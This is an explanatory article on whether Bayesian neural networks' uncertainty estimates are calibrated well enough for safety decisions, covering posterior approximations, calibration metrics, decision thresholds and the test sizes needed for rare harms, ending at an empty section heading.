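# Are the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks calibrated well enough for safety decisions?

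## What a Bayesian neural network reports and when a risk estimate is good enough to act on

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. An ordinary network turns an input, such as a medical scan or a description of a proposed action, into one output. A Bayesian network produces many outputs, one for each plausible setting of its weights, and averages them into a probability. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. It is appealing for safety because a system can use wide disagreement among the plausible networks as a reason to stop or ask a person. How far anyone can rely on this depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a probability of 10% should happen 10% of the time.

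Ordinary classifiers also output numbers that add up to one, and people readily read them as probabilities. This reading has little statistical basis, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023). The primer cites a 2019 result by Matthias Hein and colleagues on networks built from rectified linear units, a very common design. When a training input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, such a network's confidence can approach certainty, even though the input no longer resembles anything in the training data.

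### From one network to an average over many

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the multipliers in those sums, and modern networks have millions or billions of them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs come close to the known answers in the training data. Ordinary training keeps only the final set of weights, even though other sets might have fitted the data equally well and predicted something different for a new case.

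Bayesian inference keeps them, in proportion to their plausibility. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

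The denominator only makes the total probability equal one. The usual prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, over each weight, and Arbel and colleagues find no theoretical evidence that it is better than the alternatives. Hardly anyone has beliefs about a single weight among millions, so the distribution over input-output functions that the prior implies matters more in practice.

For a new input $x$, the posterior predictive probability of an outcome $y$ is the average over all networks, weighted by the posterior:

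$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so the sum on the right approximates it. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, which is to draw $M$ sets of weights from the posterior, run the input through each resulting network, and average the outputs.

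Suppose only two networks are possible, both equally plausible beforehand, and the training data are three times as probable under the first as under the second. Their posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first network gives an action a 0.001 chance of causing harm and the second gives it 0.009, the posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.009 = 0.003. Three quarters of that figure comes from the less plausible network. This is typical of rare harms, where a minority of networks with high estimates can account for most of the average.

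### Randomness in the world and gaps in knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as sensor noise, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right function, and more data could reduce it.

The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs, for a yes-or-no outcome, from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (even odds). Write $p_m$ for the prediction of network $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average prediction. The decomposition that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review is:

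$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is the average amount by which knowing the right weights would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome. Here is the arithmetic for four pairs of equally weighted networks.

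| Probabilities from the two networks | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.0039 and 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Both networks in the first pair give the outcome a probability of 0.5. In the second pair, one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, so each is confident but they disagree. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell which case applies.

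As the pair at 0.6 and 0.4 shows, the measure stays small when the individual predictions are vague, even if they disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this observation to 2023 work by Lisa Wimmer and colleagues. The measure can also be very small for rare harms. The predictions in the last pair differ by a factor of 39 about the risk, but the epistemic term is only about 0.002 bits. An alarm with a threshold tuned on everyday classification would probably never go off for such harms.

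The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either under a different choice of model and inputs. For example, braking distance seems partly random when a model's only input is the car's speed, but some of that randomness becomes predictable when the wetness of the road is added as an input.

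More data should shrink the epistemic part. Jain and Bates (2025) prove in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that in large samples the mutual information falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. They assume that some setting of the weights matches the true process and that the training data come from that process.

The data a model receives in use often differ from the data it was trained on. This difference is called dataset shift. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, making every image slightly darker. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as an X-ray of a hand for a model trained only on chest X-rays. Epistemic uncertainty should rise in both cases, and Jospin and colleagues list this among the main benefits of the Bayesian approach. But Bayes' rule alone does not ensure it, because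 the plausible networks also have to make different predictions for the unfamiliar input. Whether they do depends on the prior and on which of these networks the approximation finds.

### How practitioners approximate the posterior

Six methods recur in the literature. One is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape where networks that fit the data well lie in the valleys. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for a while, accepts or rejects the end point by a fixed rule, and repeats. The accepted positions follow the true posterior if the run is long enough, but every step requires a pass through the whole training set. When Pavel Izmailov and colleagues applied the method to modern networks in 2021, they needed a large number of specialised chips.

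Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight. An optimiser adjusts the centres and widths to bring the combined distribution as close as possible to the true posterior. This doubles the number of values to learn. The method also ignores every dependence between weights, so it tends to underestimate uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation starts from an already trained network. It measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their final values, and uses a Gaussian with that curvature as the posterior. Practitioners often apply it only to the last layer, which takes little compute and no retraining but treats the earlier layers' weights as certain.

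Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the network is used, so repeated passes on the same input give slightly different outputs, and the spread of those outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. The dropout rate affects both the size of that spread and how strongly training restrains the network.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) records a network's weights during the final phase of training and fits a Gaussian to them. It then samples networks from that Gaussian and averages their predictions. The method needs only one training run.

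A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting points. It averages their predictions with equal weight. The method needs no new mathematics, but five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

The posterior of a large network has many separate peaks, or modes, each representing a different way of fitting the data. Mean-field inference, Laplace, dropout and SWAG usually explore the area around a single peak, while the members of an ensemble land on different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this the main reason ensembles have generally outperformed the less computationally demanding Bayesian methods on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated.

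A method that misses some of the peaks can greatly underestimate the risk of a rare harm. Suppose four networks estimate the risk of an action at 0.0001 and a fifth estimates it at 0.01. The average is about 0.002. A method that never finds the fifth network returns 0.0001, about twenty times lower, and reports almost no disagreement.

### Do deep ensembles count as Bayesian?

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov disputed that label in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They argued that Bayesian prediction aims to average over plausible networks, and that a few networks from different peaks of the posterior can come closer to that average than many samples from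 around one peak. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) described this approximation as replacing the posterior with equal point masses at local best fits. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023), Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues unified ensembles and variational inference by treating both as optimisation over probability distributions.

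The argument against calling a plain ensemble Bayesian is that a Bayesian approximation should approach the true posterior as the computing budget grows, and a plain ensemble does not. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasting, points out that the members sit only at the posterior's peaks, so even an infinite number of them would miss its shape in between. The same study reports that ensemble schemes with a convergence guarantee have not beaten the plain kind, which suggests that the missing guarantee matters little in practice. Ensembles do have a more modest guarantee that, on standard measures of forecast error, the averaged prediction is never worse than its members are on average. That guarantee does not limit how far either is from the true frequencies.

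Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the Bayesian label for deep ensembles with a different argument. They allow the prior to take any form and choose the one that makes the training data most probable. That prior puts all its mass on networks that fit the data as well as any network can. Because these networks all fit equally well, the data do not change their relative probabilities, and the posterior equals the prior. If each ensemble member has reached this best possible fit, averaging over the ensemble is exact Bayesian averaging under that prior. The proof is sound, but a prior learned from the data, with all its mass on five networks, hardly describes what anyone believed beforehand, and it rules out every network that the five training runs did not reach.

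Jain and Bates estimate uncertainty without the Bayesian interpretation. They retrain networks on randomly reweighted copies of the training data and separate the resulting disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to the randomness of training. An ensemble captures only the part due to training, but that part was the larger one in their experiments, which would explain why ensembles work well.

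Current practice mixes ensembles with Bayesian methods. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that learn from large numbers of datasets to output posterior predictive probabilities directly. It treats ensemble members as draws from separate peaks of the posterior and also starts Monte Carlo samplers from each of them. Whether a method counts as Bayesian matters little for a safety decision, because even an exact posterior can be badly calibrated if the prior is poor, and a non-Bayesian ensemble can be calibrated well.

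### The threshold for acting

Suppose a system can either carry out an action or stop. Stopping costs 1 unit, perhaps a delay or a few minutes of a person's time. Harm costs 1,000 units, and an action that goes well costs nothing. If the probability of harm is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $1{,}000\,p$ and stopping has a certain cost of 1. Acting is the cheaper choice when $1{,}000\,p<1$, that is, when the harm probability is below 0.001. In general:

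$$\text{act only if}\quad p<\frac{\text{cost of stopping}}{\text{cost of harm}}$$

Now suppose the model estimates a 0.0005 probability of harm for a class of actions that cause harm with a frequency of 0.002. The estimate is below the threshold, so the system acts. Over 100,000 such actions, the estimate implies 50 harms at a cost of 50,000, but about 200 harms occur, at a cost of 200,000. Stopping every time would have cost 100,000. The system makes the wrong choice every time because of an error of 0.0015, which would hardly show in an average over all the model's predictions.

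Far larger errors can be harmless, because an error changes the decision only when the estimate and the true frequency are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the estimate is 0.02 and the true frequency is 0.3, the system correctly stops. If the estimate is 0.00001 and the true frequency is 0.0005, the estimate is wrong by a factor of fifty, but acting is still correct. When an error does change the decision, its direction affects the size of the loss. If the figures in the main example are swapped, so that the estimate is 0.002 and the true frequency is 0.0005, the system stops when it should have acted. This loses half a unit per case, compared with a full unit for the overconfident error.

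The miscalibrated model leads to the wrong decision only if harm is between 500 and 2,000 times as bad as stopping, which puts the threshold between 0.0005 and 0.002. If harm is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01 and both risk figures are below it, while at 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.0001 and both are above it.

This rule uses only the averaged probability. Two networks that both give 0.0008 lead to the same decision as two that give 0.0001 and 0.0015, which is to act, at an expected loss of 0.8. The disagreement matters once there is a third option, such as asking an expert. If the expert could tell which of the disagreeing networks is right, the system would act if it was the one giving 0.0001 (a loss of 0.1) and stop if it was the other (a loss of 1), for an average loss of 0.55. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.25. When both networks give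 0.0008, learning which one is right doesn't reduce the expected loss.

Many deployed systems rank cases by an uncertainty score and pass the most uncertain few per cent to a person. Unlike the cost rule, which needs an accurate risk estimate, this needs only a sensible ordering.

A perfectly calibrated model can still lead to avoidable losses. If a quarter of all actions cause harm with a frequency of 0.002 and the rest never do, a model that outputs 0.0005 for every action is perfectly calibrated. The system then always acts, with an average loss of 0.5. If the model could identify the dangerous quarter, the system would stop only for those actions, and the average loss would be 0.25.

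How well calibrated a Bayesian neural network must be therefore depends on the decision. Its estimates have to fall on the correct side of the risk threshold for stopping, especially in cases close to it, and that threshold depends on how bad harm is compared with stopping. If harm is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is one in 1,000, so the estimates must distinguish a frequency of one in 2,000 from one in 500. A test set of a few hundred cases may well contain no harm.

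## How calibration is measured and how much data a risk claim needs

Calibration tests group many predictions and compare the stated probabilities with how often the event occurred, because a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. If a model gives an action a 10% chance of causing harm and nothing happens, the true chance could still have been 1% or 50%.

Write $f(x)$ for the probability that a model gives to an event for input $x$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability $p$ that it outputs,

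$$P(Y=1\mid f(X)=p)=p$$

This condition applies to each group as a whole, so half of the cases with an estimate of 0.1 could have a true risk of 0.2 and the other half no risk. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) use a stricter definition in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, in which the estimate must equal the long-run frequency at every input. They point out that no experiment can confirm that this holds.

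### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the test cases into bins by predicted probability and plots one point per bin. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average prediction and the vertical axis shows the observed frequency. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal, and a point below it means the model's probabilities in that bin are too high.

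Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ test cases, with average prediction $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\bigr|$$

Here is an example with 1,000 patients and a model that estimates each one's risk of a complication.

| Bin | Patients | Average prediction | Complications | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
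|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 49 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.40 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.039. The estimates are off by about 4 percentage points on average, but by 15 points for the hundred patients with the highest estimates.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised both tools in deep learning. It reported that calibration had worsened as networks became more accurate, and that temperature scaling, a simple correction applied after training, could largely fix the problem. Calibration did not worsen in all later designs. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of training methods for calibration, cites a 2021 comparison in which newer architectures such as vision transformers were both accurate and well calibrated.

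### What a low average error can hide

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 patients go into a single bin, the average prediction is 0.205 and the observed frequency is 0.194, so the same predictions have an ECE of 0.011. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, a problem that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose half the patients in a bin have estimates of 0.02 and a true frequency of 0.08, and the other half have estimates of 0.08 and a true frequency of 0.02. The average prediction and the overall frequency are both 0.05, so the gap is zero.

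Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, but they don't work for rare harms because predicted risks of 0.0005 and 0.002 both fall into the first bin. Bins with equal numbers of cases can separate the two. However, *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) warns that when a model's outputs cluster near 0 or 1, the bin edges can be close enough to cause numerical problems.

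Narrower bins also contain fewer cases, so their observed frequencies vary more by chance. In a bin of ten cases that each have a true probability of 0.5, the observed frequency will often be 0.4 or 0.6, and the expected gap from 0.5 is 0.12. A perfectly calibrated model tested with many such bins would have an ECE of about 0.12, compared with 0.013 if each bin held 1,000 cases. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be higher or lower than the true error, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

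Most networks give almost every input a slightly different probability, which leaves only one test case at each value. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Every outcome is 0 or 1, so comparing each prediction with its own outcome gives an error of at least a third, however large the test set is. Binning and smoothing help only if neighbouring predictions have similar errors. Without some such assumption, no estimator reliably converges on the true calibration error, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026).

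*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted correction function. Its estimate of the average absolute error is unbiased if the function correctly identifies whether each prediction is too high or too low. Learning the direction of each error is easier than learning its size, but the tester still has to do it from limited data.

ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe an event that happens 75% of the time and a perfectly calibrated model that outputs 0.75 for every case. If each prediction is lowered by a tiny amount when the event is going to happen and raised by the same amount when it is not, the ECE rises from 0 to about 0.375. The change makes no difference to most users, but anyone who acts on a threshold of exactly 0.75 now makes the wrong choice every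 time.

Because ECE is an average, it can be low even when the estimates for a small group of cases are very bad. If a model is calibrated for 99% of cases, and for the remaining 1% it predicts a probability of 0.1 for an event that happens half the time, the ECE is only 0.004. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026), a study of hospital data, found much higher calibration error for the positive class (condition present) than for the negative class, regardless of the number of bins. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that familiar cases dominate any measure computed over a whole test set, so errors on outliers hardly affect it.

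### Scoring rules and sharpness

A scoring rule assigns each prediction a penalty based on what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference $(p-Y)^2$. The log score is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. Neither needs bins, and both are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating its true belief. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is

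$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

which is smallest at $p=q$.

When all the cases in a group have the same prediction, the average Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

*Calibeating* (2022) traces this split to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1972), and adds that the log score has an equivalent split. Refinement loss is low when the model separates the cases into groups where the event nearly always or almost never happens. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives "sharpness" as the older name for this quality.

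If every patient in the table had exactly the average prediction for their bin, the calibration loss would be 0.003 and the refinement loss 0.110, which add up to a Brier score of 0.113. A model that outputs 0.194 for everyone has no calibration loss but a worse Brier score, 0.156, because it doesn't distinguish between patients.

Part of the refinement loss comes from randomness that no model using the same inputs could remove. The rest is what *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) calls the grouping term, the information lost when cases with different risks receive the same estimate. The earlier model, which gave every action a harm probability of 0.0005 although only a quarter were dangerous, has no calibration loss. Its grouping term is 0.00000075, or 0.15% of its Brier score, yet removing it would halve the average cost of the model's decisions.

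The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. If the true frequency of a harm is 0.002 and the model's estimate is 0.0005, the expected Brier score is 0.1% worse than with the correct estimate, while the expected log score is 9% worse. The log score is infinite if the model outputs a probability of zero and the harm then occurs.

### Coverage for numerical predictions

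When the outcome is a number, such as a braking distance, the model outputs a distribution over possible values. The usual test is interval coverage. If $L(x)$ and $U(x)$ are the ends of a 90% prediction interval, then the interval should contain the observed value in 90% of cases:

$$P\bigl(L(X)\le Y\le U(X)\bigr)=0.9$$

Coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose the intervals contain the true braking distance 95% of the time on dry roads and 45% of the time on wet ones. If one drive in ten is on a wet road, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Testers also report the width of the intervals, since a model can reach any coverage by making them wide enough.

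Coverage alone does not show whether the misses are on the dangerous side. A 90% interval normally leaves 5% of the probability on each side, but all the misses could be distances above the upper end. A finer check records, for each test case, the probability that the model gave to values at or below the observed one. These probabilities, called probability integral transform values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is calibrated. *VOLTA* cites their use in reliability diagrams for regression.

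### How many trials a rare harm needs

Suppose harm occurs in 1 case in 1,000. A model that outputs zero for every case has an ECE of 0.001, about a fortieth of the figure for the patients above. Its Brier score is 0.001, compared with 0.000999 for a model that always outputs the true rate. Both of its scores are close to zero, the best possible value, but a system relying on this model would carry out every harmful action.

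A more direct test counts the harms among the actions that the system would carry out. If the true harm rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. To rule out a rate above $r$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-r)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

Supporting a claim that the rate of harm is below 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without any harm, or about 4,700 trials if one harm occurs. For a threshold of 0.0001, it takes about 30,000 trials without any harm.

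A system that is safe enough can easily fail this test. If its true rate of harm is 0.0005, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without harm.

Observed frequencies are also poor probability estimates when there are few trials. After one harm-free trial, the observed frequency of harm is zero. Grefsrud and colleagues show that treating this frequency as the probability amounts to using a prior with all its mass at 0 and 1, which leads to complete certainty after one observation. With a flat prior over the rate of harm, the estimated probability after $n$ harm-free trials is $1/(n+2)$, which is 1/3 after one trial and about 0.0003 after 3,000.

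Checking estimates close to the threshold takes even more data. Suppose the model gives a class of actions a harm probability of 0.0005, and the tester wants to know whether the true rate is 0.0005 or 0.002. The tester picks a number of harms at which to reject the model's estimate. A false alarm means rejecting a correct estimate, and a miss means accepting the estimate when the true rate is 0.002.

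| Cases | Expected harms at 0.0005 | Expected harms at 0.002 | Reject at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1 harm | 14% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 harm | 39% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 harms | 7% | 15% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 12 | 7 harms | 3% | 5% |

With 300 cases, the test misses the higher rate more often than it detects it. It takes about 6,000 cases to bring both kinds of error down to 5% or less. All of these cases must have estimates near the threshold, so if only 2% of actions do, the tester has to run 300,000 actions to collect enough. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use, so 3,000 variations on one scenario provide much less evidence than 3,000 different scenarios.

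### Measures tied to decisions

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives an error of 0.0015 the same weight at every predicted probability, although the error changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold for acting. Several newer measures are based on the decisions that people make with the estimates.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose decision calibration. Let $\ell$ be a user's loss function and $\delta$ a rule that turns predictions into actions. Let $\hat Y$ be an imaginary outcome drawn with the model's own probabilities. The model is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

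$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(f(X)))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,\delta(f(X)))\bigr]$$

for every loss function in the set and every rule that is optimal under one of them. The left side is the average loss that a user would expect from the predictions alone, and the right side is the loss that actually follows.

This guarantees that the user's expected average loss is accurate and that the user cannot do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set. The earlier example, where the model estimates a harm probability of 0.0005 and the true frequency is 0.002, violates the condition. If stopping has a loss of 1 and harm has a loss of 1,000, the user expects an average loss of 0.5 per action, but the actual average is 2.

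Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, with a network that was about 90% accurate. A hypothetical hospital used the network's predictions to decide whether to treat. The true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss, but the two nearly matched after they recalibrated the network for decisions. The number of test cases needed for this recalibration grows with the number of actions and outcome categories, not with the number of distinct predictions. The guarantee applies to the average over a population, so the hospital could not promise any individual patient a low expected loss.

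On classification benchmarks, ECE usually compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. Zhao and colleagues prove that calibration in this sense is decision calibration for only one kind of user, who loses the same amount for every wrong answer and a fixed smaller amount for declining to answer. A user for whom a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm doesn't fit this description, so a low benchmark ECE doesn't show that this user can safely act on the estimates.

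Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration* that forecasts with a good Brier score can still mislead a user whose payoffs the forecaster does not know. In their example, an event happens in half of all rounds, and the forecaster always outputs 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score of 0.2 is better than the 0.25 for always outputting 0.5. Suppose a user can bet on the event, winning 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it does not, or against it, winning 0.1 if it does not happen and losing 0.9 if it does. A user who assumes a probability of 0.5 always bets on the event and earns 0.4 per round on average. A user who trusts the forecasts earns only 0.3, mainly because the event sometimes happens when the forecaster outputs 0.

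U-calibration error is the largest extra penalty, across all bounded proper scoring rules, that a forecaster receives compared with stating the event's overall frequency every time. A low value guarantees that users with any bounded losses do about as well as they would by relying on that frequency. Calibrated forecasts always have low U-calibration error, since it is at most four times the total calibration error, but some miscalibrated forecasts have it too.

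The guarantee is weak for rare harms because the standard of comparison is low. If 1 action in 2,000 causes harm, a model that outputs 0.0005 for every action has no U-calibration error, but it does not distinguish the dangerous actions from the safe ones.

Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, which is the largest accumulated error over any interval $I$ of predicted probabilities:

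$$\sup_{I}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\in I\}\bigr]\Bigr|$$

If each bin in the patient table is treated as a single prediction, the two upper bins overestimate the risk and together contribute 0.010 + 0.015 = 0.025. No other interval has a larger error, so the cutoff error is 0.025. For anyone who acts on a threshold, replacing the estimates with corrected ones could reduce average loss by at most twice the cutoff error, as long as the correction preserves the order of the estimates. Unlike ECE, the cutoff error can be estimated from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

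Rossellini and colleagues scale losses to lie between 0 and 1. If harm is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, then stopping every time gives a loss of about 0.001 on that scale. Even a cutoff error of 0.01 allows an avoidable loss of up to 0.02, which is 20 times the loss from always stopping. Measuring the error precisely enough is also difficult. With 95% confidence, their general bound on the sampling error falls below 0.001 only at about 500 million cases. The bound is loose because it covers every interval and every data distribution at once. A tester who cares about one threshold can use the simple counts above and needs only thousands of cases near it.

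Bairaktari and colleagues object that corrections which preserve the order of the estimates catch only some kinds of miscalibration. Their alternative, soft-binned calibration decision loss, covers all corrections and needs roughly as little data, but the user must round the estimates to a grid before acting on them. If the measured loss is 0.01, the grid points are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, and the procedure randomly rounds each small estimate to 0 or 0.0078. A system that should stop whenever the estimate exceeds 0.001 would then stop for only 26% of the actions with an estimate of 0.002, and for 6% of those with an estimate of 0.0005.

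### Testing the disagreement between networks

These measures all use the averaged prediction, but a Bayesian neural network also reports how much its plausible networks disagree. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes epistemic calibration as a test of that second output. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the whole distribution of predictions that the networks make for input $x$. A model is epistemically calibrated if, for every such distribution $\Psi$ with mean $\Delta_\Psi$,

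$$P(Y=1\mid\Pi(X)=\Psi)=\Delta_\Psi$$

Ordinary calibration groups cases by their average prediction. Epistemic calibration also separates cases by the individual predictions, so cases where two networks both output 0.5 form a different group from cases where they output 0.9 and 0.1. To be calibrated in this sense, the event must happen half the time in each group.

Suppose the actions to which the networks assign an average harm probability of 0.002 fall into two equal groups. The networks agree on the first group, where the harm frequency is 0.0005, and disagree on the second, where it is 0.0035. The overall frequency is 0.002, so ordinary calibration holds, but epistemic calibration does not. A system that uses only the average would stop for all of these actions, although half of them have a harm frequency below the threshold of 0.001.

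Hoarau proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. The definition requires the outcome's frequency to always equal the mean prediction, so two sets of predictions with the same mean have the same frequency, however much their spreads differ. The spread can still help a system decide whether to ask an expert.

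Hoarau also restates epistemic calibration as a condition on the variance. The average squared distance between the networks' predictions $\phi$ and the true frequency $q$ must equal the variance of the predictions. This looks like a check on whether the networks disagree by the right amount, but the algebra in Hoarau's own proof shows otherwise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Psi}\bigl[(q-\phi)^2\bigr]=(q-\Delta_\Psi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$$

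The variance appears on both sides of the condition for epistemic calibration and cancels, leaving only the squared error of the mean. If the true frequency is 0.5, two networks that predict 0.4 and 0.6 pass, as do two that predict 0.1 and 0.9, because both pairs average 0.5. Epistemic calibration is therefore a stricter test of the averaged prediction, and a model can pass it even if its networks disagree far too much or too little.

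The estimator, expected epistemic calibration error, sorts the test cases into clusters in which each network's predictions are similar. For each cluster, it takes the squared gap between each network's average prediction and the observed frequency, averages these squared gaps over the networks, and subtracts the average variance. The score is the average size of this difference, weighted by the number of cases in each cluster. Hoarau proves that the score converges on the true value as the numbers of cases, networks and clusters grow, if the frequencies vary smoothly with the predictions. On an artificial problem with a known answer, about 200 clusters gave a good estimate from 10,000 test cases.

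Hoarau compared several methods on that artificial problem, which has two overlapping classes. Bayesian logistic regression, a model with a single linear boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated because its assumptions were correct. The random forest, an average of many decision trees, did worst among the methods the framework was designed for.

The harder test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, split into ten yes-or-no tasks such as truck or not truck. DropConnect, a relative of dropout that switches off individual weights, scored 0.00 on all ten. Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and a last-layer Laplace approximation scored 0.00 or 0.01, and the random forest scored about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression scored 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on trucks, giving it the second-worst average of these methods. Hoarau attributes this to its linear boundary, but the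 boundary was linear in all ten tasks, so a failed fit on the truck task seems at least as likely.

These scores are squared, so they look smaller than the errors behind them. A score of 0.01 means a typical gap of 0.1 between the average prediction and the true frequency, and a score that rounds to 0.00 can still mean a gap of 0.07. If a model gave every action a harm probability of 0.0005 when the true frequency was 0.002, its true epistemic calibration error would be only 0.00000225.

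## Theory: how a prior over weights becomes a prior over functions

Nobody can collect calibration test cases for every kind of input that a system may meet. On inputs unlike the training data, a Bayesian neural network's probabilities depend heavily on its function-space prior, the distribution over input-output functions that its weight prior implies.

### Drawing a random function

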